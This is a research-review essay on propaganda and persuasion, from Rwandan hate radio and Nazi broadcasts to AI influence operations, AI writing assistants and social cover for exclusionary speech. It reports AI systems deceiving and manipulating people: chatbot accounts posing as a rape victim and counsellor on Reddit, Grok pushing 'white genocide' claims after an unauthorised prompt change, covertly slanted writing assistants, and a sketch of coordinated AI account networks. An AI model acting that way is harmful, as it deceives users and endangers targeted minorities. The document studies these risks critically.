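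Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) reports that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some replies, the researchers used another AI model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The ethics commission had approved values-based arguments, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

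The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said it could not prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quoted Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who described the experiment as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers later withdrew public access to the draft, and Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against them, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported.

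Even without the ethical problems, the result would be hard to use. People who post on this forum have asked to be challenged, unlike a neighbour who finds a pamphlet in the letterbox. A delta is a public gesture, and it doesn't show what the poster thought a month later. Human commenters often write only a quick remark, which makes them easy to outperform for an AI that writes a full reply every time. The invented identities are the most serious problem for the comparison. When an AI posing as a rape survivor changes someone's mind about sexual violence, the claimed experience may be the reason, and an honest AI couldn't use it.

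One of the comments was openly hostile to a religious group, blaming its members for "the deaths of hundreds of innocent traders and farmers and villagers". The Zurich project is therefore a rare case of researchers exposing people to AI-written hostility toward a minority without their consent. But a delta records only whether a comment changed the poster's mind about the question under discussion, not how the accusation affected readers' views of the group.

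## Propaganda in the world: radio, film, social media and AI influence operations

Researchers cannot ethically broadcast calls for genocide to test their effects, so economists study propaganda that extreme through natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's attitudes determined who received the message. With radio, this is often a hill that blocks the signal to one village but not to a similar village nearby. A difference in violence between the two villages is then evidence of the broadcasts' effect.

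These studies measure votes, denunciations and killings after weeks or years of exposure, which survey experiments cannot do, but they rarely measure people's private attitudes.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists founded the Rwandan radio station RTLM in 1993. During the 1994 genocide, which killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. These broadcasts were far more extreme than a pamphlet calling a religious minority inferior.

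*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses terrain maps to predict which parts of 1,065 villages could receive the station. Signals are stronger near a transmitter and on high ground, and either might be correlated with violence for other reasons. The analysis therefore compares villages within the same commune (a local district) and adjusts for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they are. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happens to block the signal. The paper measures violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village.

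In villages with one standard deviation more radio coverage (about 23 percentage points more of their area), 12 to 13% more people took part in the violence. Nationwide, this effect amounts to about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia members, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of 16,000 of these militia members to broadcasts received in neighbouring villages. Listeners may have gone to nearby villages to recruit, or people may have joined in after seeing others kill and loot unpunished.

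The Rwandan radio station RTLM could have led Hutus to join the genocide without making them think any worse of Tutsis, so "persuasion" describes its effect only loosely. After extremists seized power in April 1994, RTLM in effect spoke for the government. It told Hutus that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis, and that anyone who refused was an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was real, since militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

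Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott's measure of radio reception is a poor guide to who listened. The 1991 census recorded radios in 34% of households, but by that measure only about 20% of the population had reception. Many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where signals are better than in the valleys, and they may have taken their radios with them, as farmers in Zambia and Kenya did. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

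Errors like these could also make the estimate too low. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would miss part of the station's effect. Danning also found that adding radio reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of participation. That counts against a large effect, but a cause of a tenth of the violence could easily go undetected among larger causes.

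Danning cites another analysis, which compared whole communes and found no link between reception and killing. This is a weak rebuttal, because comparing whole communes gives up the adjustment for regional differences that the original design depends on. Scott Straus's interviews with 210 perpetrators are harder to dismiss. He found that local people had mobilised most of them, and the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. This suggests that the station spurred on a limited number of organisers, which also fits Yanagizawa-Drott's result for neighbouring villages. The 10% figure is probably more precise than the data allow.

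### Nazi radio, and the towns where it backfired

German radio carried opposite political messages within a few years, so the effects of each can be compared. From 1929, the Weimar government slanted political news in its own favour and denied the Nazis airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the programmes. The gap in Nazi support between towns with good reception and other towns reversed when the content did, which should not have happened if the gap had merely reflected other differences between the towns.

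Radio reduced the Nazi vote when broadcasts supported the Weimar government and increased it after the Nazis took control of them. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the 18.2% they received. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. Assuming four voters listened to each registered set, the persuasion rate was about 37% for the pro-government campaign and 10% for the Nazi one. The Nazis had less time to broadcast, and many of the poor workers they were trying to win over did not own a radio.

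Adena and colleagues conclude that restricting extremist speech helps protect a fragile democracy, but the 1930 result doesn't quite establish that. People in places without radio heard no Nazi broadcasts either, so the comparison measures the effect of pro-government news, not of keeping the Nazis off the air.

Later in the 1930s, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations of Jews and 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many of the deportations began when an ordinary German denounced someone. Radio had opposite effects in different towns. The researchers identified places with a long history of antisemitism from records of pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. Where a pogrom had occurred, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a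 stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

Survey experiments rarely find that an argument pushes people the other way, so this result is unusual. The two findings may be compatible, because the German study measured cooperation with a regime. Someone who knew the broadcasts were false could have become warier of the Nazis, and less willing to inform on a neighbour, without feeling any differently about Jews. Fourteenth-century violence is also a remote measure of attitudes in the 1930s. When Adena and colleagues instead used votes for an antisemitic party in 1924, radio again had more effect in more hostile places, but it typically had no effect in the least hostile ones.

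Much of Germany is too flat for hills to determine which towns got a good signal, as they did in Rwanda, so the study also relies on distance from transmitters, which tended to stand near big cities. The researchers adjusted for closeness to cities and found almost no link between signal strength and election results from before radio carried political news. The reversal in radio content in 1933 also makes the voting results more convincing. It gives less support to the results on deportations and letters, because the content did not change direction again.

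### A radio priest and a film about the Klan

Extreme messages have also spread without government backing. In the 1930s, the Catholic priest Charles Coughlin drew 30 million Americans a week to a radio programme that combined attacks on President Franklin Roosevelt with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) found that Roosevelt did worse in the 1936 election in places more exposed to the programme. The study again relied on terrain, and exposure one standard deviation higher cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by about two percentage points (*Tianyi Wang*, a profile on sciencenews.dk). In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 6 to 20% in typical studies of news media.

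A vote against Roosevelt isn't an exclusionary attitude. People who could receive Coughlin's broadcasts heard the whole programme, so comparing places where terrain made reception better or worse can't separate the effect of his antisemitism from that of his economic grievances or his standing as a priest with Catholics, among whom the effects were larger. Pro-Nazi groups were also more common in places with better reception. This evidence is more relevant, but a few committed people can found a local branch without changing anyone else's opinion.

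The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* portrayed Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. Each showing needed special equipment and an orchestra, so the film toured the United States for nearly five years, reaching counties at different times. In a paper also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang (2023) used these staggered arrival dates to study the film's effects and found that a lynching was about four times as likely as usual in the month after it reached a county.

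That result rests on very few events, since only 15 of the 621 counties on the tour had a lynching or race riot in the year after the film arrived. By the standard test, the rise in lynchings narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the rise in riots falls well short (p = 0.30). But when Ang gave counties random arrival dates 500 times, only two runs produced a larger jump in lynchings in the first month than the real dates did. Ang also found little sign of violence after showings of *Mickey*, a comedy that sold more tickets.

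To estimate longer-term effects, Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914 with counties that didn't, since the film could be shown only where there was a venue. He estimated that a showing made a county more than 60 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930, though this applies only to counties where having a theatre determined whether the film was shown. Only 31% of all counties had a chapter. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film, having had a theatre was unrelated to the Klan's later presence, as one would expect if the film was responsible.

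The economist Robert Kaestner, in *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”* (2023), rejects the whole analysis as "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise after 1919 and its collapse after 1924. The timing gives his objection some support, since Klan membership stagnated during the film's tour and grew rapidly only after the organisation set up a recruiting department in June 1920. A plausible compromise is that the film gave the Klan a flattering legend, along with the burning crosses and uniform white robes that the original Klan never had, and that recruiting accounted for the rest of its growth.

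The lynchings and riots occurred mostly in counties with larger Black populations and more racial violence in their past. Ang reads this as a sign that the film helped people who were already racist act together.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Social media differ from radio and film because users choose much of what they see. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between 2015 and early 2017, from graffiti to arson and assault. To measure how heated the subject was each week, the study counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). In weeks with many such posts, incidents rose most in municipalities where the page had many followers.

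An early draft of Müller and Schwarz's study, from 2018, drew the objection that people who follow the AfD on Facebook and people who attack refugees may live in the same places for the same reasons. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) argued that the correlation was too neat to be an effect of propaganda and looked like two measurements of nearly the same thing. Müller and Schwarz had tried to capture ordinary Facebook use by counting people active on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. Euronews (2018) reported doubts about this measure, and Schwarz replied that it was meant only to give a sense of general use. The measure certainly rests on little data, since the researchers could place fewer than five Nutella users in the average municipality.

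Outages are better evidence against the objection, because they don't change who lives in a town. Müller and Schwarz found that the link between anti-refugee posts and attacks disappeared when Facebook went down across Germany or a local fault cut off a municipality's internet.

The summary statistics in the 2019 draft give reason for caution about both tests. Facebook outages occurred in only nine of the 111 weeks, and local internet outages covered roughly 300 of almost 500,000 combinations of municipality and week. At the average rate, 300 combinations with working internet would have about two attacks, so finding none during the outages would not be surprising. The outages support the idea that Facebook contributed to the violence, but they provide little information about the size of its contribution.

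Müller and Schwarz argue only that social media spread existing hostility and may push some people into acting on it, not that they create hatred "out of thin air". In the published version (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), they add that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports did.

### A radio drama that changed norms

Researchers also ran a true experiment on radio in Rwanda, this time with a message of reconciliation. For a year, some Rwandans listened to a soap opera about prejudice and violence between two fictional communities, while a control group listened to one about health. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media*, found that the reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was socially normal and how they behaved, on matters such as intermarriage, trust and speaking up in disagreement. It did little to change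 their personal beliefs.

So people can start to act differently because their idea of what others accept has changed. If hostile broadcasts work in the same way, a survey of private attitudes in Rwanda in 1994 might have missed much of RTLM's effect. The parallel is limited, because Paluck's listeners discussed the programme in groups, and this seems to have been part of how it worked. Someone who reads a pamphlet alone learns only that one person was willing to print it.

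### What the damaging cases had in common

The table shows who was behind each message, how much of it people received, and whether an organisation was ready to turn hostility into action.

| Case | Who was behind it | Exposure | Organisation on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM | A popular station that became the voice of the government | A year of broadcasts | Militias down to village level |
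| Nazi radio | The state, with no rival on the air | Five weeks before the 1933 election, then years | The Nazi party and the police |
| Coughlin | A famous priest | Weekly programmes over several years | Pro-Nazi groups in some places |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | An acclaimed film that the president had shown in the White House | Usually one three-hour showing | The new Klan, which advertised beside the showtimes in Atlanta |
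| AfD page on Facebook | The most followed German party on the site | Posts every week | None that the study identifies |

Wide reach is the only feature plainly common to all five cases. Repetition looks important in most of them, but the film had an effect without it. Existing hostility mattered wherever researchers could check for it, in the German towns with a history of pogroms and in the American counties with a history of racial violence.

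An essay that an AI writes for a stranger has none of these things. The columnist's newspaper would give the op-ed against refugees some reach and a little authority, and the columnist could return to the theme every week. The pamphleteer can at best deliver copies to local letterboxes. If a local movement were already attacking the minority, the same pamphlet would be far more dangerous, because sympathisers could learn from it that others shared their views. The AI usually cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

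The worst propagandists could also write their own material. Ferdinand Nahimana, one of RTLM's founders, wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read on air, so an AI that refused to draft them would hardly have slowed the station down. RTLM also had a transmitter and government backing, which most people who ask an AI for an argument do not have.

However, AI is making two items on the list easier to achieve. It can repeat a message endlessly in new words, and it can run many accounts that appear to belong to different people. A single essay provides neither, but the campaign group's chatbot comes closer to the first, and covert influence operations attempt both.

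### AI campaigns and influence operations so far

AI influence operations have had little visible success. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in countries such as Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far a campaign spreads. Several used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts, apparently because they were getting no replies from other people.

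The models of 2024 were much less persuasive than today's, so the first report is a poor guide to what a current model could do. But real people weren't reading what those operations produced, and better writing would not have solved that problem.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experiments showing that AI can change minds, but similarly argues that the harder part is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate from Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but modest, given that AI produces the text almost for free.

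Campaigns had a chance to try the technology openly in the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of candidates using chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. One was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" and called the decision to use a chatbot probably the most complicated of the campaign. In one campaign that Tadepalli mentions, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. The effects measured in experiments may well apply to those few, since most experimental conversations last less than an hour.

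Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were effective, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed.

This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Like other advertisements, AI-generated ones can't answer viewers' questions and usually have a tiny effect. A shift of a point or less would be impossible to distinguish from everything else that moves voters in a midterm, and polls would already include people who had changed their minds weeks earlier. The Republicans might also have done slightly worse without the advertisements. The election makes it hard to believe that AI advertising moved voters by several points, but an effect that large would have been surprising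 anyway.

None of this evidence separates attempts to turn people against a minority from other propaganda. Such a campaign might find a more receptive audience than one about trade policy, because hostile posts can draw on existing resentment, as they seem to have done on the AfD's page. It might also do harm while reaching very few people. An operation that frightens members of one small community, or provokes one person to violence, could rank low on a scale designed to measure mass influence.

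### Grok and the problem of reach

A chatbot with millions of users already has an audience for whatever claims it makes. Grok, which is built into the social network X, made unprompted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, an idea popular among white nationalists. Its maker, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

An exclusionary claim could spread more easily this way than through an essay written on request. A single edit was enough to put the claim in front of people who had not gone looking for it, through a source that many of them consulted for facts. It is unclear whether anyone came to believe the claim, because there was no comparison group and many users learned about the episode as a malfunction.

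A version of Grok that made the claim only to people asking about South Africa would have been harder to catch. In the eight-week stealth experiment, a chatbot's passing remarks barely changed opinions, so such a version would probably have little effect on most users. People who ask about South Africa at length would be more exposed. Tadepalli sets aside another possibility, that an AI in control of a platform could influence people by choosing which human posts they see rather than by writing messages itself.

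### Would covert success be visible?

People who worry about AI influence operations can reply to sceptics that a successful one would not appear in developers' reports. Those reports describe the campaigns that developers caught, which were probably clumsier than the ones they missed. Developers also see only what happens on their own services, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have no record of a campaign that ran a freely available model on private hardware.

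This is a fair point about the reports, but on its own it would excuse any lack of evidence. It explains missing evidence of small effects much better than missing evidence of large ones. If covert AI accounts had made a country markedly more hostile to immigrants, surveys would show the change even if nobody could trace its cause. In the United States, the share of people who want less immigration fell by almost half between 2024 and 2026. Immigration policy and the news can explain that fall without AI, and propaganda may have slowed it, but the country did not swing sharply toward exclusionary views. Hostility toward a small religious group could grow with less notice, because few surveys measure it.

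The better reason to worry about AI influence operations is that AI accounts could coordinate. Today's fake accounts mostly post without forming relationships, and Tadepalli doubts that anyone changes their mind because of a remark by an unknown account. The Midas Project found hundreds of accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and there is no sign that they convinced anybody. In a more capable network, hundreds of AI accounts could build up ordinary-looking histories, befriend members of a local forum, and only then begin to agree with one another that a minority is a problem. No single post would need to be persuasive, because readers would get the impression that many of their neighbours felt this way. Paluck's experiment suggests that such impressions can change behaviour even when they don't change beliefs.

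It is unclear how well that would work. Paluck's drama ran for a year, and its listeners met and talked face to face. Online acquaintances may have less influence. The network would also need a real audience that keeps paying attention, which earlier operations failed to get. A developer trying to prevent this kind of harm would learn more from an account's behavior, such as requests for hundreds of personas with matching opinions, than from the wording of any one post.

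## Effects on expression, on the writer and on the people targeted

Someone who already wants mass deportation may have kept quiet for years because colleagues would think them a bigot. An essay arguing for it gives them something respectable to quote, even though it doesn't change their view. The essay can also affect an immigrant who comes across it, and the person who asked for it if they started out unsure.

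### How a reason lowers the cost of speaking

Social cover is a respectable-looking reason that makes it socially safer to voice a stigmatised view one already holds. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Justifying Dissent* by how people infer a speaker's motives. Listeners can't see why someone supports a harsh policy, so they guess, and the speaker's reputation suffers if the guess is unflattering.

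In an invented town, ten people dislike immigrants and publicly call for mass deportation. Ten more dislike immigrants equally but stay silent to protect their reputations. Everyone who speaks up is hostile to immigrants, and the neighbours treat them as such. Then a widely reported study claims that immigrants commit more crime, and it persuades ten people who had nothing against immigrants to call for deportation too. Only half of the 20 speakers are now hostile, so the neighbours can't tell whether any particular speaker is. The social penalty for speaking falls, and some of the silent ten join in, although they already believed what the study claimed.

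In slightly simplified notation, a person speaks when

β(w + t) > γ(a − t̄)

The left side is the satisfaction a person gets from speaking their mind. It grows with w, the good they think the policy would do, and with t, how much they would like the policy regardless of its consequences, for instance because they dislike immigrants. The right side is the social penalty for speaking, where a is the audience's estimate of the speaker's t, and t̄ is the average t in the population. The weight β is how much the person cares about self-expression, and γ is how much they care about reputation.

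An argument that persuades the speaker raises w. It can also lower a by giving the speaker cover, but only if the audience knows that the speaker has seen it. A study read in secret can therefore change the reader's mind without giving them any cover.

An exclusionary argument can give hostile speakers cover even if it puts off as many people as it convinces. It only has to win over enough moderates that listeners can't tell them from the hostile speakers. So an argument with an average persuasion effect of zero in an experiment could still change what people say in public.

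### A one-word difference in a tweet

In March 2021, Bursztyn and colleagues showed American Republicans and independents a 30-second clip in which the Fox News host Tucker Carlson claimed that illegal immigrants commit violent crimes at far higher rates than citizens. Then 508 of them joined a campaign to deport all undocumented Mexican immigrants immediately, and the researchers asked these participants for permission to tweet about it from their accounts.

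In one version, the tweet mentioned receiving a link to the clip before joining the campaign. In the other, "before" became "after". Everyone had in fact watched the clip before joining, so it had the same chance to persuade both groups, and both tweets linked to it. The versions differed only in whether a reader could suppose that the clip was the reason for joining. (The researchers never posted any of the tweets. They had promised to do so once they had participants from every US county, and they recruited too few people for that to happen.)

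In a second experiment, 1,082 Democrats and independents each learned of a participant who had agreed to one of these tweets. They could deny that person a $1 bonus at no cost to themselves. They also guessed whether the person had agreed to a donation to a charity for children at the border.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same pair of experiments with mostly liberal participants who opposed the movement to "defund the police". Their cover was a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. The observers guessed whether the tweet's author had supported a donation to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

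| Outcome | "After" (no cover) | "Before" (cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to post the call for deportation | 47% | 64% |
| Observers who denied the author the bonus | 80% | 74% |
| Observers who thought the author had helped the children's charity | 9% | 13% |
| Willing to post against defunding the police | 55% | 66% |
| Observers who denied the author the bonus | 47% | 40% |
| Observers who thought the author had helped the NAACP | 27% | 35% |

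These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. Cover reduced the punishment only a little, and three-quarters of observers still withheld the bonus from people who wanted mass deportation. But it had a large effect on people's willingness to post.

The wording made no reliable difference when the tweet supported saving the Amazon rainforest or abolishing daylight saving time, which carry little stigma. That makes it less likely that people just found "after" awkward. The cover effect also seems at least as important as persuasion. Separate tests of whether Carlson's clip changed private opinions had mixed results.

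All the participants in the deportation experiment had already joined the campaign and given an app access to their Twitter accounts, and most people would do neither. In a later version of the police experiment, participants only said whether they would post and didn't have to connect an account. The result was about the same, so the Twitter requirement probably doesn't explain the effect.

The liberals' results show that cover also helps people express views that aren't bigoted. Only a quarter of Democrats wanted less police spending in their area in 2021, so the article helped people voice an opinion that most of their party didn't oppose. The student's brief for lower immigration might do the same for someone who is afraid to state a common view, which is hard to call a harm. But the stigma against calling a religious minority inferior protects its members, and anything that weakens that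 stigma leaves them less protected. Mass deportation falls between these cases. People disagree about it as a policy, but 71% of the supporters in a related survey expected a serious backlash if they voiced their support on social media.

### Popularity as permission

People also speak more freely when they think others agree. The published version of *From Extreme to Mainstream*, an earlier study by Bursztyn and colleagues, centres on a 2018 survey of 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had.

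The researchers then offered each participant $1 to authorise a donation to an organisation that wants to reduce both legal and illegal immigration. The description quoted the organisation's founder on the need for a "European-American majority". Half the participants had reason to think other local people would see their decision.

| What participants learned | Accepted in private | Accepted in public |
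|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's popularity closed the gap between private and public choices, as it had in the researchers' experiment around the 2016 election. The Pittsburgh comparison alone can't separate an encouraging effect of Trump's win on public expression from a discouraging effect of Clinton's, but the 2016 experiment points to the encouraging effect.

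Observers became more lenient too. The researchers asked 1,830 people who had identified as Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave an average of 88 cents if the person had donated publicly in an area they believed Trump had won, and 78 to 81 cents in the other conditions.

Norms seem to have shifted again after the 2024 election. *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* (Dolan, 2026) describes surveys of students at a Midwestern university before and after the vote. Students surveyed after the vote saw prejudice against groups that Trump had attacked as more acceptable, and they reported more of it themselves. A similar study of the 2016 election also found that prejudice became more acceptable, but people reported less of it themselves. The 2024 study compared different students a few weeks apart,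 so something else that happened in those weeks could explain the change. Christian Crandall, a psychologist who worked on the study, argued that attitudes are hard to change but "much easier to create" when people have little existing opinion of a group. If he is right, the pamphlet would be more dangerous to a little-known minority than to a familiar one.

Stigma may also be harder to restore than to remove. In *Re-stigmatizing the radical right*, a survey experiment in Spain, simple attempts to make the radical right unacceptable again either had no effect or backfired.

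A network of coordinated AI accounts would be much better than a single op-ed at making a view seem widely held, because one op-ed shows little about how many people agree with it.

### Does an AI-written reason give as much cover?

Cover depends on listeners believing the argument persuaded the speaker. In the police experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues removed the professor's credentials and the mention of strong scientific evidence from the tweet. The effect of cover on willingness to post fell from about 11 percentage points to 5, and its effect on punishment fell from 7 points to 2. The samples were too small to establish that credibility made the difference, though the model predicts it would.

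An essay by a chatbot lacks a professor's authority. The same model also implies that the essay gives less cover than a source people come across by chance, because they have to request it, and seeking out a source reveals a motive. Someone who says "I asked ChatGPT to argue for deporting everyone, and it convinced me" invites the question of why they asked.

The speaker can avoid that question by not mentioning the AI. They might ask it for the most respectable-looking study on their side and cite only that. An earlier paper, *Disguising Prejudice*, found that people were much more likely to donate publicly to an anti-immigrant organisation when others could see that they had heard of a study claiming that immigrants increase crime. A citation may help the speaker even if the article is unconvincing, because Bursztyn and colleagues infer from the police experiments that most observers judged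 the tweet without opening the article.

AI assistance also changes how readers see a writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues and then edit an AI's version of the same opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that an AI was involved. On 0 to 100 scales, the AI-assisted writers seemed friendlier (by 4.5 points), less angry (by 3.7) and less disgusted (by 3.5), and readers thought they were better educated. In a follow-up game with real money, readers trusted them with 1.56 pence more out of 20.

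Readers are presumably slower to attribute a view to hatred when the writer seems calm, friendly and educated. But the AI-assisted writers also seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, which could make readers more suspicious. The study covered mainstream British issues, including immigration, so it doesn't show whether readers would judge a pamphlet calling a minority inferior less harshly if it were more polished.

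People who express exclusionary views probably get less social cover from an argument known to come from a chatbot than from a named expert. If the AI only finds the expert for them, they should get about as much cover as people did in the experiments, and a search engine could have found the same expert. Requiring the AI to be accurate wouldn't prevent this, because an accurate but selective statistic still gives people a respectable reason for their view.

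### What writing an argument does to its author

People can persuade themselves of a position by arguing for it. According to earlier research described in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), arguing for a view one rejects can change attitudes more strongly and durably than hearing someone else argue for it, although the advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to think of. An AI removes that difficulty by supplying arguments, but it also takes over the thinking that is supposed to persuade the writer.

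*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test with AI. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant built on GPT-3 suggested how to continue. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side without telling participants. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), more than 1,500 people took part, and those with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write in favour of its side. Their answers in a later survey leaned the same way.

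A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), extended this to political questions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues gave people biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that the topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants' attitudes shifted in the direction of the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reported that the shift was larger than when people only read prepared arguments.

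Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, suggests why. Writers felt in control and didn't notice the assistant's influence, so they saw no persuasion to guard against.

These experiments didn't concern out-groups. The nearest parallel is *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, a study of gender stereotypes in which people's choices followed the AI's slant in either direction.

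The writing experiments also differ from the four requests because the AI chose the side, without telling anyone. The columnist, by contrast, has already chosen a side and asks the AI to argue for it. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of the risk from a slanted writing tool, which could nudge millions of undecided people, than of the risk from an AI that follows instructions.

People who ask an AI for a complete draft may do little of the writing themselves. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme didn't make them edit more. A columnist could therefore publish a harder line against refugees than they intended. They might then feel bound to defend it because it appeared under their name, though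 the experiment only measured how readers saw the writers.

### Requesters who agree and requesters who don't

The pamphleteer presumably already believes the minority is inferior, so an AI can supply better wording and perhaps more confidence, but it doesn't create the belief. The student may personally favour open borders but have been randomly assigned the restrictive side of the debate. The AI would then be helping them argue against their own view, which is the classic setting for self-persuasion.

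Zhu and colleagues tested that setting by assigning 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own opinion on topics such as postal voting or oil drilling. Most argued in a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which always took the side opposite the participant's assigned one. Another 58 wrote an essay alone.

The researchers expected people who argued against their own opinion to change the most. Instead, people who defended their own opinion moved about 0.20 SD further toward the other side. They also moved about 0.43 SD further than people who defended their own opinion in a solitary essay. When participants argued against their own opinion, the AI eloquently defended what they believed, which probably cancelled some of the self-persuasion. The conversation moved them no further than the essay did.

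People seem to have been more affected by what the AI told them than by what they told the AI. About 17% of those asked to argue against their own opinion failed to do so, which would also have weakened the effect of playing devil's advocate. The essay group is the best match for a student working alone, but it was too small to reliably estimate self-persuasion.

Reading the finished brief should affect the student about as much as reading any other static message, shifting their views by a few points for a while. Practising against an AI that argues for more immigration would shift them in the opposite direction. Debate teachers have long accepted that preparing a brief can shift a student's views, and many would call that the purpose of the exercise.

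A requester who is unsure is more vulnerable. Someone who half suspects a minority of plotting and asks a chatbot to set out the case will read the argument themselves. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure in this way, and several models raised their belief by more than 10 points. A refusal could protect this person from the AI, but not from websites they might consult instead. An answer that sets out the claim and the evidence against it might also protect them, and it would give them information that a refusal would not.

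### The people the text is about

Surveys of the general public are a poor way to measure how hostile messages affect the people they describe. If a religious minority makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members, so even a severe effect on them would barely change the average.

David Frost and Adam Fingerhut (2016) asked same-sex couples to keep daily records during campaigns over same-sex marriage in their states. Greater exposure to messages against same-sex marriage was associated with worse mood and lower relationship satisfaction. The researchers didn't control which messages the couples saw, and someone already having a bad day may notice more hostile advertisements. But these were ordinary campaign arguments about a policy, so even arguments without dehumanizing language may distress the people they target.

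Hostility can also push people into politics. *Xenophobic Rhetoric and Its Political Effects on Immigrants and Their Co-Ethnics* (2015), by Efrén Pérez, reports an experiment within a national survey of Latinos in the United States. Among those who identified strongly with the group, xenophobic rhetoric reduced political trust and increased support for pro-Latino political efforts. Targets do not necessarily withdraw from public life, but if they participate more because they feel under attack, that is hardly a benefit to weigh against the harm.

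The couples and the Latino respondents all encountered the messages. The student's brief may reach a teacher and a few classmates, one of whom might be an immigrant. The op-ed reaches anyone who reads the newspaper, including refugees. The pamphlet is the most likely to hurt someone directly, because its author can choose which homes receive it.

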